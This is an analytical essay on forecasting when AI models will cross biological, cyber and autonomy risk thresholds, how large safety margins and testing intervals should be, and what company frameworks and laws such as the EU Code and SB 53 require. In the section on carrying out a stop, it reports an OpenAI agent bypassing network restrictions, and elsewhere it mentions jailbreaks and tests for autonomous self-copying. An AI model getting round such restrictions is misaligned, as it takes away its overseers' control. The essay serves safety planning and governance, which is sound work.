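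*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the views of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute called it the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

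They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the estimate for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a given level of ability. The table shows some of the median answers. The superforecasters' figures are taken from Forecasting AI Futures.

| Scenario | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 0.38% |
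| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI helps 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, plans plausible attacks and helps 90% of non-experts obtain hazardous DNA | 2.3% | 3% |

If the annual chance of an event that kills at least 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year. That increase is far above the limits on accident risk that Koessler and colleagues found in other industries.

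The superforecasters reacted much less than the experts to a high test score, but more strongly to evidence that AI had helped people. The distinction was sensible, given how little mid-2025 models helped novices in a later laboratory trial.

Participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With two safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The first required companies to keep their models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The second was a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. A single developer couldn't achieve this, because it can't pass the law or stop a competitor from publishing its weights.

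### Passing the virology test five years early

The test in the second scenario is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, reports that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and that experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

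Each virologist answered questions from their own specialties, so that the comparison would be fair, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered, according to Forecasting AI Futures. It still got more than half the questions wrong, so a model that beats nearly all experts on this test can give a lot of bad advice.

Most participants in the risk study did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen levels, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards using most participants' forecasts would have introduced them at least five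 years late.

If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, the result should also have raised the risk estimate for 2028 to around 1.5%. But when the institute asked 77 other forecasters almost the same question after August 2025, their median estimate was again 0.3%.

One possible reason is that they were different people. Another is that a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of its condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains this with an election. If a bad economy makes the opposition more likely to win, an opposition victory is evidence of a bad economy but doesn't cause it. Similarly, an expert in early 2025 might have expected AI to pass the virology test within a year only if AI in general improved startlingly fast. Her 1.5% would then have reflected all the other abilities AI would have gained. A third possibility is that people take a test less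 seriously once a model has passed it. A company could guard against this by writing down in advance what it will conclude from a given score.

### Too optimistic about novices

The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* before it finished. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that this time the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

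The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the 30 biosecurity experts were in between. Perhaps virologists have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small and few people in the trial succeeded, so the ranking is only weak evidence that general forecasting skill is more useful here than knowledge of virology.

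After they learned the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Most of their answers for 2026 were close to 7%, but they had already seen one another's forecasts, so this agreement isn't strong evidence that the figure is right. One disappointing trial may also have made them too pessimistic about newer models.

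Forecasts of the catastrophe itself are much harder to check. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A year without an outbreak would hardly change either group's Brier score. A good record on short-term questions doesn't show which group is right either, because participants' accuracy on such questions in the 2022 tournament showed no link to their views on long-term risks. A developer can therefore trust forecasters' dates for test results more than their estimates of what those results would lead to.

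### Are forecasters usually too slow?

Experts and forecasters usually underestimate AI progress on tests of ability. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four mathematics and language tests, and experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. A developer that prepares for any outcome with at least a 5% forecast probability would therefore have prepared for this one if it had relied on the experts, but not if it had relied on the superforecasters.

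The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models three between them, so the five-year forecasting error depended on only a few problems.

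The panel's forecasts of time horizons are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

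The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. If they had assumed a doubling every four months, they would have predicted more than six hours. They also expected a model to reach eight hours only in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028. The experts' date implies that the next doubling after 2026 would take well over two years. At four months per doubling, a model would get from Mythos's level to eight hours in less than six months. METR's measurements are imprecise for such long tasks, so one result doesn't prove the panel wrong, but nothing in the data so far supported the slowdown the experts expected.

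These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from the same few years, and anyone surprised by how fast models improved was likely to be wrong on many questions at once. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts think forecasters made a single large, correlated error and might be more accurate after it. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past doesn't suit a field changing this quickly.

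Forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and in the laboratory trial. The trial matters more for thresholds because it measured what people achieve with AI. But the AI Digest's respondents underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they predicted would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025 and which reached $30.4 billion. Together, these results don't show that AI always spreads into the world more slowly than test scores suggest. Physical work by beginners may be an especially hard case.

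A developer should therefore expect a model to cross a hacking threshold before a panel's median date, because the model can do most of the work itself. For a weapons threshold, the developer needs separate dates for when a model reaches the test score and when it gives novices real help, which could be much later. Treating these as the same date would lead to a false alarm, but waiting for proof that the model helps novices would leave no time to prepare.

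### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make such forecasts by reading the news and relevant data and giving a probability with reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with human forecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the best model at the time, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026 the institute believed the gap had closed, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

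Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models aren't being compared with people forecasting today. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human superforecasting, but the objection is fair. Live competitions avoid this problem. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, for the first time. In another Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

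Forecasting with AI systems mainly saves a developer money and time. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI system can estimate the chance of crossing every threshold by each of a dozen dates, and update those estimates after each new test result. Adding more systems doesn't always improve the forecasts. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI systems did about 12 points worse than the professionals.

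But skill on general questions may not carry over to questions about AI. ForecastBench draws its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have expected AI progress to be slower than it turned out to be. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Researchers at the institute said that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. About a year earlier, the institute also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. A developer can use such a system to quickly forecast when a test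 score will be reached, but has less reason to trust its estimate of how much that score would add to the risk.

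## How large should the safety margin be, and how often should tests be repeated?

AI has usually reached test scores earlier than forecasters expected, so a developer can't safely wait until the forecast date to start on safeguards. The developer needs an alert threshold low enough to finish them in time, even if the warning comes late and the test understates what the model can do.

### The four parts of a margin

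A model may pass the alert threshold the day after a test, and the developer then finds out only at the next one. While the developer builds safeguards, its models keep improving. The model may also be better than its score, because testers did not elicit its full ability or because the test had too few tasks or faulty ones. A formula for the safety margin *M* combines these four allowances:

*M* = 2^((interval + build time) / doubling time) × elicitation factor × error factor

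*M* is the capability threshold divided by the alert threshold. Suppose a developer tests every 4 months, needs 6 months to build safeguards and expects abilities to double every 4 months. It also assumes that the model can do twice as much as testers get out of it, and that the score may be too low by a further factor of 1.5. Over the 4 months between tests and the 6 months of building safeguards, abilities would grow by a factor of 2^(10/4), or about 5.7, so *M* is 5.7 × 2 × 1.5, or about 17. If the capability threshold is tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, the alert threshold should be tasks that take about 57 minutes.

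Published time horizons allow a rough check of this example. OpenAI's o3, which was available by April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes and would have set off the alert. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in April 2026, so the developer would have had a year's notice. But a developer using the doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 would have had a margin of only 8.3 and an alert threshold of 1 hour 56 minutes, which o3 would have just missed. If the next test, four months later, had set off the alert, eight months would have remained, still enough for safeguards that take six.

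Any change that saves four months halves the margin in the example. Continuous testing would reduce the margin from 17 to 8.5, and so would building the safeguards in two months instead of six. If the safeguards were ready in advance, a margin of 6 would be enough.

Delays increase the margin needed. In 2024 Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month, and adding that month to the example raises the margin to 20. A developer that waited for the results of an eight-month laboratory trial before it started building would need a margin of 68. It should therefore start building on the basis of a quick test and use the slower study to decide whether to continue. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that automated tests are quick but often reveal too little, while studies with human participants take longer but give better evidence of real risk.

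### Are factors of 2 and 1.5 enough?

The elicitation factor of 2 may be much too small for hacking. AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon rose about sevenfold when testers allowed more tokens. A factor of 7 would raise the margin to 59. Testers who already use large token budgets need a smaller factor, so a developer can reduce its margin by allowing more tokens in each test.

Bova and colleagues' model of testing provides a way to estimate the error factor. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k*, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than *x* units is exp(−*k* × *x*), and the average shortfall is 1/*k*. If one unit is a doubling of ability and *k* is 2, the more sensitive of the two cases described earlier, the average shortfall is half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. An error factor of 1.5 would then be too small in 31% of cases. A factor of 2.8 would be too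 small in only 5% of cases, and would raise the margin from 17 to 32.

Multiplying cautious values for every part can also make the margin larger than necessary, because the worst cases rarely all happen together. A developer that knows roughly how likely each error is can combine the probabilities instead, as the simulations in risk models do.

### When progress speeds up

The margin grows rapidly as the doubling time shortens. The table keeps every other assumption from the first example.

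| Doubling time | Margin | Alert threshold if the capability threshold is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 7 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 4 months | 17 | 57 minutes |
| 3 months | 30 | 32 minutes |
| 2 months | 96 | 10 minutes |

A developer that discovers the change late will have set its alert threshold too high. Suppose it chose a margin of 17 when the doubling time was four months, and the doubling time then fell to two. That margin equals 4.1 doublings, which now take just over eight months, but the developer may need ten. Its safeguards would be almost two months late even if its tests measured the model perfectly. If the model were also better than its score by the assumed factor of 3, the safeguards would be five months late.

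Errors of this size have already happened. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon doubled every eight months, which gives a margin of 7. Later estimates put the doubling time at 67 to 91 days, which raises the margin to between 30 and 70. A developer should therefore base the margin on the fastest growth it considers plausible and recalculate it whenever the trend changes.

### Where the formula fails

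The formula works only for abilities that grow at a fairly steady rate. If models can't do a task at all until they gain one missing skill, a low alert threshold gives no extra time to respond, because no score rises beforehand. AISI's simulated network attack has a milder version of this problem, where a single hard step can delay progress for several generations of models.

The formula also works only if capability is measured on a scale where it makes sense to call one model 17 times as capable as another, and most benchmark scores aren't. If the capability threshold is 80% on a multiple-choice test with four options, a seventeenth of it is just under 5%, far below the 25% a model would get by guessing.

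For tests without a guessing floor, a developer can work in log-odds and subtract the margin instead of dividing by it. Suppose a model's log-odds of success rise by 0.2 a month, and the developer allows a further 1.0 for elicitation and error. The margin for ten months is then 10 × 0.2 + 1.0 = 3.0. If the capability threshold is a score of 80%, which is log-odds of 1.4, the alert threshold is 1.4 − 3.0 = −1.6, or a score of about 17%.

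Time horizons do allow ratios, but Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. A model that reached an alert threshold of 10 minutes, as in the last row of the table, would probably reach 30 minutes soon afterwards, so much of the apparent margin would give hardly any warning.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for its tests to trigger when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real threshold. This sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue while the tests ran.

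In the worst case, a model narrowly passes one test as safe and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next test. With a sixfold safety margin, that leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the model reaches the capability threshold. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses, as an illustration, a ninefold increase in effective compute a year, in which computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, growth by a factor of 1.5 takes about two months. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, it would take about one month.

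Safeguards that take six months to build can't be finished in two. Anthropic's 2023 plan was to pause training and deployment until they were ready, so its margin didn't have to cover the building time. A company that isn't willing to pause needs a much larger margin. Anthropic's margin of 6 matches the margin without building time in the example at the start of this section only by coincidence, because Anthropic's is measured in effective compute and the example's in task length.

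Anthropic also considered testing after every twofold increase once models became more dangerous. With a sixfold buffer, this would have left room for a further threefold increase, or six months of growth at the ninefold rate. These conversions to months use average growth rates, but one training run can bring a fourfold increase within weeks, which is a good reason to schedule tests by compute as well as by the calendar.

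It was harder to build a test that triggered at the right place. For the ability to operate and copy itself autonomously, Anthropic planned tasks that would take a human specialist 2 to 8 hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks set off the alert. Anthropic accepted a single success because a model that succeeded 10% of the time would probably be easy to improve. Such a model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so the test was fairly cautious. Anthropic chose half the tasks as a conservative figure that would create the buffer, but gave no evidence that this corresponded to a sixfold difference in effective compute. A year later, it admitted that it could not predict such buffers with confidence.

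The policy also covered misplaced buffers. If a test turned out to trigger too early, Anthropic would write a new test and update the policy before resuming training. If a model had already passed the real threshold, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights at once and consider deleting them.

### From fixed buffers to judgement

Other companies also began with fixed intervals. OpenAI (2023) planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It did not specify the size of a buffer. Instead, a team would forecast changes in risk and report monthly to the company's leadership and board, and some duties would begin once OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a given risk level.

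| Policy | When the company tests or reports | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | 6× in effective compute |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every increase of more than 2× in effective compute, or a major breakthrough | None |
| Anthropic, 2024 | After 4× in effective compute or 6 months of later improvements | None, but an informal forecast to the next test |
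| OpenAI, 2025 | New or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra updates | None |

In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. According to its list of changes, the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. With a doubling time of four months, the three extra months multiply the necessary margin by 1.7. The longer interval can still be worthwhile if better tests reduce the elicitation and error factors by more than that, but Anthropic published no figures showing whether they did.

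The revision also replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold before the next full round of tests, barring surprising advances in widely available techniques. If a model was just below the threshold, the company could allow less than a fourfold increase in effective compute before testing again. For AI research, it set an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. It aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. The checkpoint is an alert threshold that doesn't depend on effective compute, although nobody stated how far below the real threshold it lay.

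OpenAI dropped its twofold interval too. Its 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, covers every frontier model the company plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. Some companies in METR's survey kept fixed intervals. Microsoft checks its models for early signs of dangerous abilities at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

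Since February 2026, Anthropic's regular deadline has been for publishing a risk assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that these Risk Reports cover all the company's public models and any internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. They also assess overall risk, which the documents published with each new model do not. By July 2026, Anthropic allowed a report to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. With the longest interval between reports, one could therefore be seven months out of date before the next appeared. If abilities doubled every four months, they would grow 3.4-fold in that time. The company must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. How well this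 requirement works depends on what Anthropic considers significant.

A developer that relies on judgement instead of a fixed buffer can take account of a new technique that nobody foresaw when it wrote the policy. But outsiders could check whether Anthropic had tested after a fourfold increase more easily than they can check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. A developer could keep both advantages by publishing its current margin with the assumptions behind it, and revising the margin when those assumptions change.

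### Why effective compute became a poor trigger

Effective compute was a reasonable trigger for repeating tests while most progress came from pretraining. In 2023 Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as a model's loss on a test set. If a new model's loss matched what an older training method would have reached with four times the compute, its effective compute had risen fourfold.

Reasoning training broke this link, because it makes models much more capable without lowering their loss. If Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures correctly, a company that tested only when loss fell would have had little reason to test between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Larger inference budgets also let the same model work for longer and complete harder tasks. Its effective compute stays the same, because it has had no further training.

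Anthropic anticipated part of this problem in 2024. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining and counted later improvements in calendar months, because it could not measure their effect precisely.

One possible fix is to include the later gains, measured by the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues. If pretraining improves by a factor of 1.5 and a new technique has the same effect as five times the training compute, the combined increase is 7.5-fold. That exceeds the sixfold buffer, although the pretraining improvement alone would not have triggered a test. But the same technique can help far more in one subject than in another, so a developer would need a separate figure for each dangerous capability. To get those figures, it would have to run the tests that the trigger was meant to schedule.

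A large increase in compute is still a good reason to test. A developer also needs to set a maximum time between tests, and should test again after any major change in training methods, tools or inference budgets. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, lists time and inference compute alongside training compute as possible triggers for lighter tests.

### How much risk should the margin leave?

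No margin can make a late warning impossible, so the developer has to decide what chance of one it will accept. It should act when

probability of crossing × loss avoided > cost of acting early

Here the probability is the chance that, if the developer waits for another test before starting work on safeguards, a model will cross the threshold before they are ready. The loss avoided is the harm that starting now would prevent in that case. The cost of acting early includes the work itself, delayed products and safeguards that obstruct legitimate users.

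If timely safeguards would avert a loss twenty times the cost of starting now, the developer should start if the probability of needing them exceeds 5%. If the safeguards would stop only half the harm, the threshold rises to 10%. This doesn't mean weak safeguards justify waiting longer, because the developer may have better options, such as withholding the model.

The accepted probability determines the margin. In another invented example, a developer expects that if it waits, the model's real ability will be three doublings above its current score by the time the safeguards are ready. This gap is made up of 2.5 doublings of growth over ten months and half a doubling that the test missed. The developer represents its uncertainty about the gap as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling.

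| Accepted chance that safeguards come too late | Margin |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 25 |
| 1% | 40 |

On these assumptions, a margin of 17 leaves a 14% chance that the safeguards will be late. A developer that states only its margin therefore leaves out an important choice. Better forecasts also allow a smaller margin. If the standard deviation were half a doubling, a margin of 14 would be enough to reduce the chance of late safeguards to 5%.

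### The "cannot rule out" rule

Some developers treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold unless they can show that it hasn't. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would do this if it could not make the case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. It expected that it might have to treat models this way for a substantial period, even though none was demonstrably close.

This is the decision rule with a low break-even probability, such as 5%, and "ruled out" means that the probability is below that point. In the earlier example of a rule-out test, a developer with a 5% break-even point would at first add safeguards only if the model passed. Once the test was saturated, a pass left the estimate at 10%, which is above 5%, so the developer would still add them.

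The rule can therefore take effect because the tests have become too easy, even if the danger hasn't grown. This gives a developer a reason to pay for better tests, since only stronger evidence can justify removing the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model has skills whose absence experts thought was holding attackers back, developers may add precautionary safeguards or simulate more of the attack to measure the risk directly.

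One objection to such a rule is that most of its alarms will be false. If a developer's estimates are accurate and it acts at exactly 5%, the model will not have crossed the threshold in 19 of 20 cases. The decision rule still justifies these alarms if the safeguards are no more burdensome than the developer assumed. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had implemented its third level of safeguards at reasonable cost. It doubted that this would hold at higher levels, and pointed to a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". If the safeguards aren't available, the developer has to hold the model back, perhaps for years, to act as though it had crossed. The break-even probability then rises, unless the possible loss rises in proportion.

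The damage to trust is harder to include in the calculation. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution and found that its uncertainty about the risk left it with a weak case for action by the whole industry.

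This experience supports only part of the objection. It shows that an uncertain warning persuades few outsiders, which would be true even of a first warning. It doesn't show that people stopped believing warnings because earlier ones had proved false, and nobody has established that those precautions were false alarms. But if a company says of every new model that it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, readers can't tell a model that is probably harmless from one that has almost certainly crossed.

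Relaxing the rule would protect trust but make more warnings late, which is a bad tradeoff when the safeguards are easy to add. A developer can instead keep the rule for its own safeguards and publish the probability behind each decision. Other companies and governments would have less reason to act on an announced 10% chance of a crossing than on a 70% chance, even if the developer adds the same safeguards in both cases. Outsiders could check whether about one in ten of the 10% warnings proved right, although each company has so few thresholds that this would take many years.

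## What should a forecast set in motion, and what do the rules require?

When a forecast or an alert gives a developer a few months' notice, the developer has to decide which safeguards to start first. Some take much longer to build than others, and some are needed sooner. For example, the weights of a dangerous model need protection as soon as they exist, but filters on customers' requests aren't needed until release.

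### Working back from a date

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that one of its models will cross a threshold by 1 October 2027, and would release such a model three months later. It can work backwards from those two dates. The building times in this table are invented.

| Safeguard | Needed by | Time to build | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | 1 October 2027 | 9 months | 1 January 2027 |
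| Monitoring of the model's actions | 1 October 2027 | 4 months | 1 June 2027 |
| Contracts and secure access for outside testers | 1 October 2027 | 3 months | 1 July 2027 |
| Misuse filters | 1 January 2028 | 6 months | 1 July 2027 |
| Vetting of the first customers | 1 January 2028 | 2 months | 1 November 2027 |

The choice of 5% matters because if the developer plans from its median date for the crossing, 1 July 2028, it will start on security on 1 October 2027, when it may already have the weights it meant to protect. It can start cheap preparations at a probability below 5%. It can also build a filter early and switch it on only after an alert, which spares legitimate users if the alarm turns out to be false.

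Outside testers can't start until the model exists, so their work has to fit between October and January. If it takes two months, the developer has one month left to fix any problems they find.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the developer learns that progress has sped up, and brings every deadline forward by three months. It can still finish the monitoring if it starts that day, and it has a month to spare on the filters and the testers' contracts. But the security work it began in January will be three months late. The developer could train the model anyway and keep it in a closed test environment, or use it internally and withhold it from customers. Either way, the weights would exist before they were secure, and the developer could avoid that only by delaying training.

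A developer should settle these choices in advance, because they are harder to make once a product is waiting to be released. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already begun to encrypt and protect the weights more strongly, restrict access to networks and tools, and add monitoring. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says affected work will stop for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. This rule is better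 than a fixed-length pause, which can end before the safeguards are ready.

The developer also needs a way to carry out the stop. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of its agents bypassed network restrictions in September, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project's own shutdown mechanism.

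Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The board committee's oversight is important because the leaders who can reject a warning are also responsible for the company's revenue. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, when the company decides that a model's risk is acceptable, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. If it included a forecast among those conditions, it would know when to reopen the decision.

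### What the companies' own frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches different requirements to different thresholds.

| Threshold | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High: the model meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity, High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | The same, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
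| AI self-improvement, High: the model is worth a very good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Security controls |
| Critical, in all three areas | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI uses the High threshold for self-improvement partly to plan for the Critical one. It expects the Critical level to require such large investments in security and safety research that it must have made significant progress on them by the time it reaches High. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell the company when the work must be finished, because nobody knows how long it will take to get from High to Critical.

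OpenAI may resume developing a Critical model once it has specified adequate safeguards. This weakens the rule, because a company can specify a safeguard much faster than it can build one. The framework partly makes up for this by also requiring OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI also applies its Critical rules to models it forecasts will become Critical, but it doesn't state how likely that must be, so it could decide either way on whether to apply them to a model with a 10% chance.

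OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its practice, but outsiders can still hold it only to the old text.

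Since version 3, in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has relied on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals for safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger. The roadmap lets anyone see whether Anthropic is behind schedule, but a safeguard can be on schedule and still arrive after the model it was meant for. Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause if safeguards weren't ready would have covered that gap, but version 3 dropped it. Readers therefore also need to know when Anthropic expects its models to cross each threshold.

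In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind committed to writing a response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold by passing a set of early-warning tests. A company that waits until then to write the plan loses some of the warning time the alert provides. By September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was also routinely applying some mitigations before models reached critical levels.

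SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to cover large internal rollouts, as well as releases, once a model reaches certain critical levels. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside the critical ones, and a stricter security standard. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement but its governance section as thin. Google DeepMind still relies mainly on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

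### What governments require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than these company texts by calling for a forecast. Developers that sign it divide each risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. They also allow a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

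This is close to what a developer needs for its own planning. It also lets a regulator compare the estimate with what later happens and ask for an explanation if a company is repeatedly surprised.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the Code, describes three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. The top two hacking tiers closely match the company's High and Critical thresholds. The document doesn't estimate when models will reach each tier, but it is only a public summary, and the full version that OpenAI supplies to the EU's AI Office may include these estimates. Publishing them would let other developers and the public prepare as well.

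Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its EU reports on its most capable models. If abilities double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months. OpenAI must also revise a report when further training or new integrations increase the risk, which should catch some faster changes.

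California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. The framework must explain how they assess dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't have to estimate when a model will have them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to start building safeguards at a 5% forecast probability therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate", which gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

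Companies can also write one document for the law and another for themselves. thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI also has two frameworks, and says the one it wrote for itself may go beyond what the law requires. Lawfare notes that provisions of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up can spend investors' money on a powerful model long before those provisions apply to it.

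### Twelve frameworks, graded

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage score, quoted the relevant text, explained the score and suggested an improvement.

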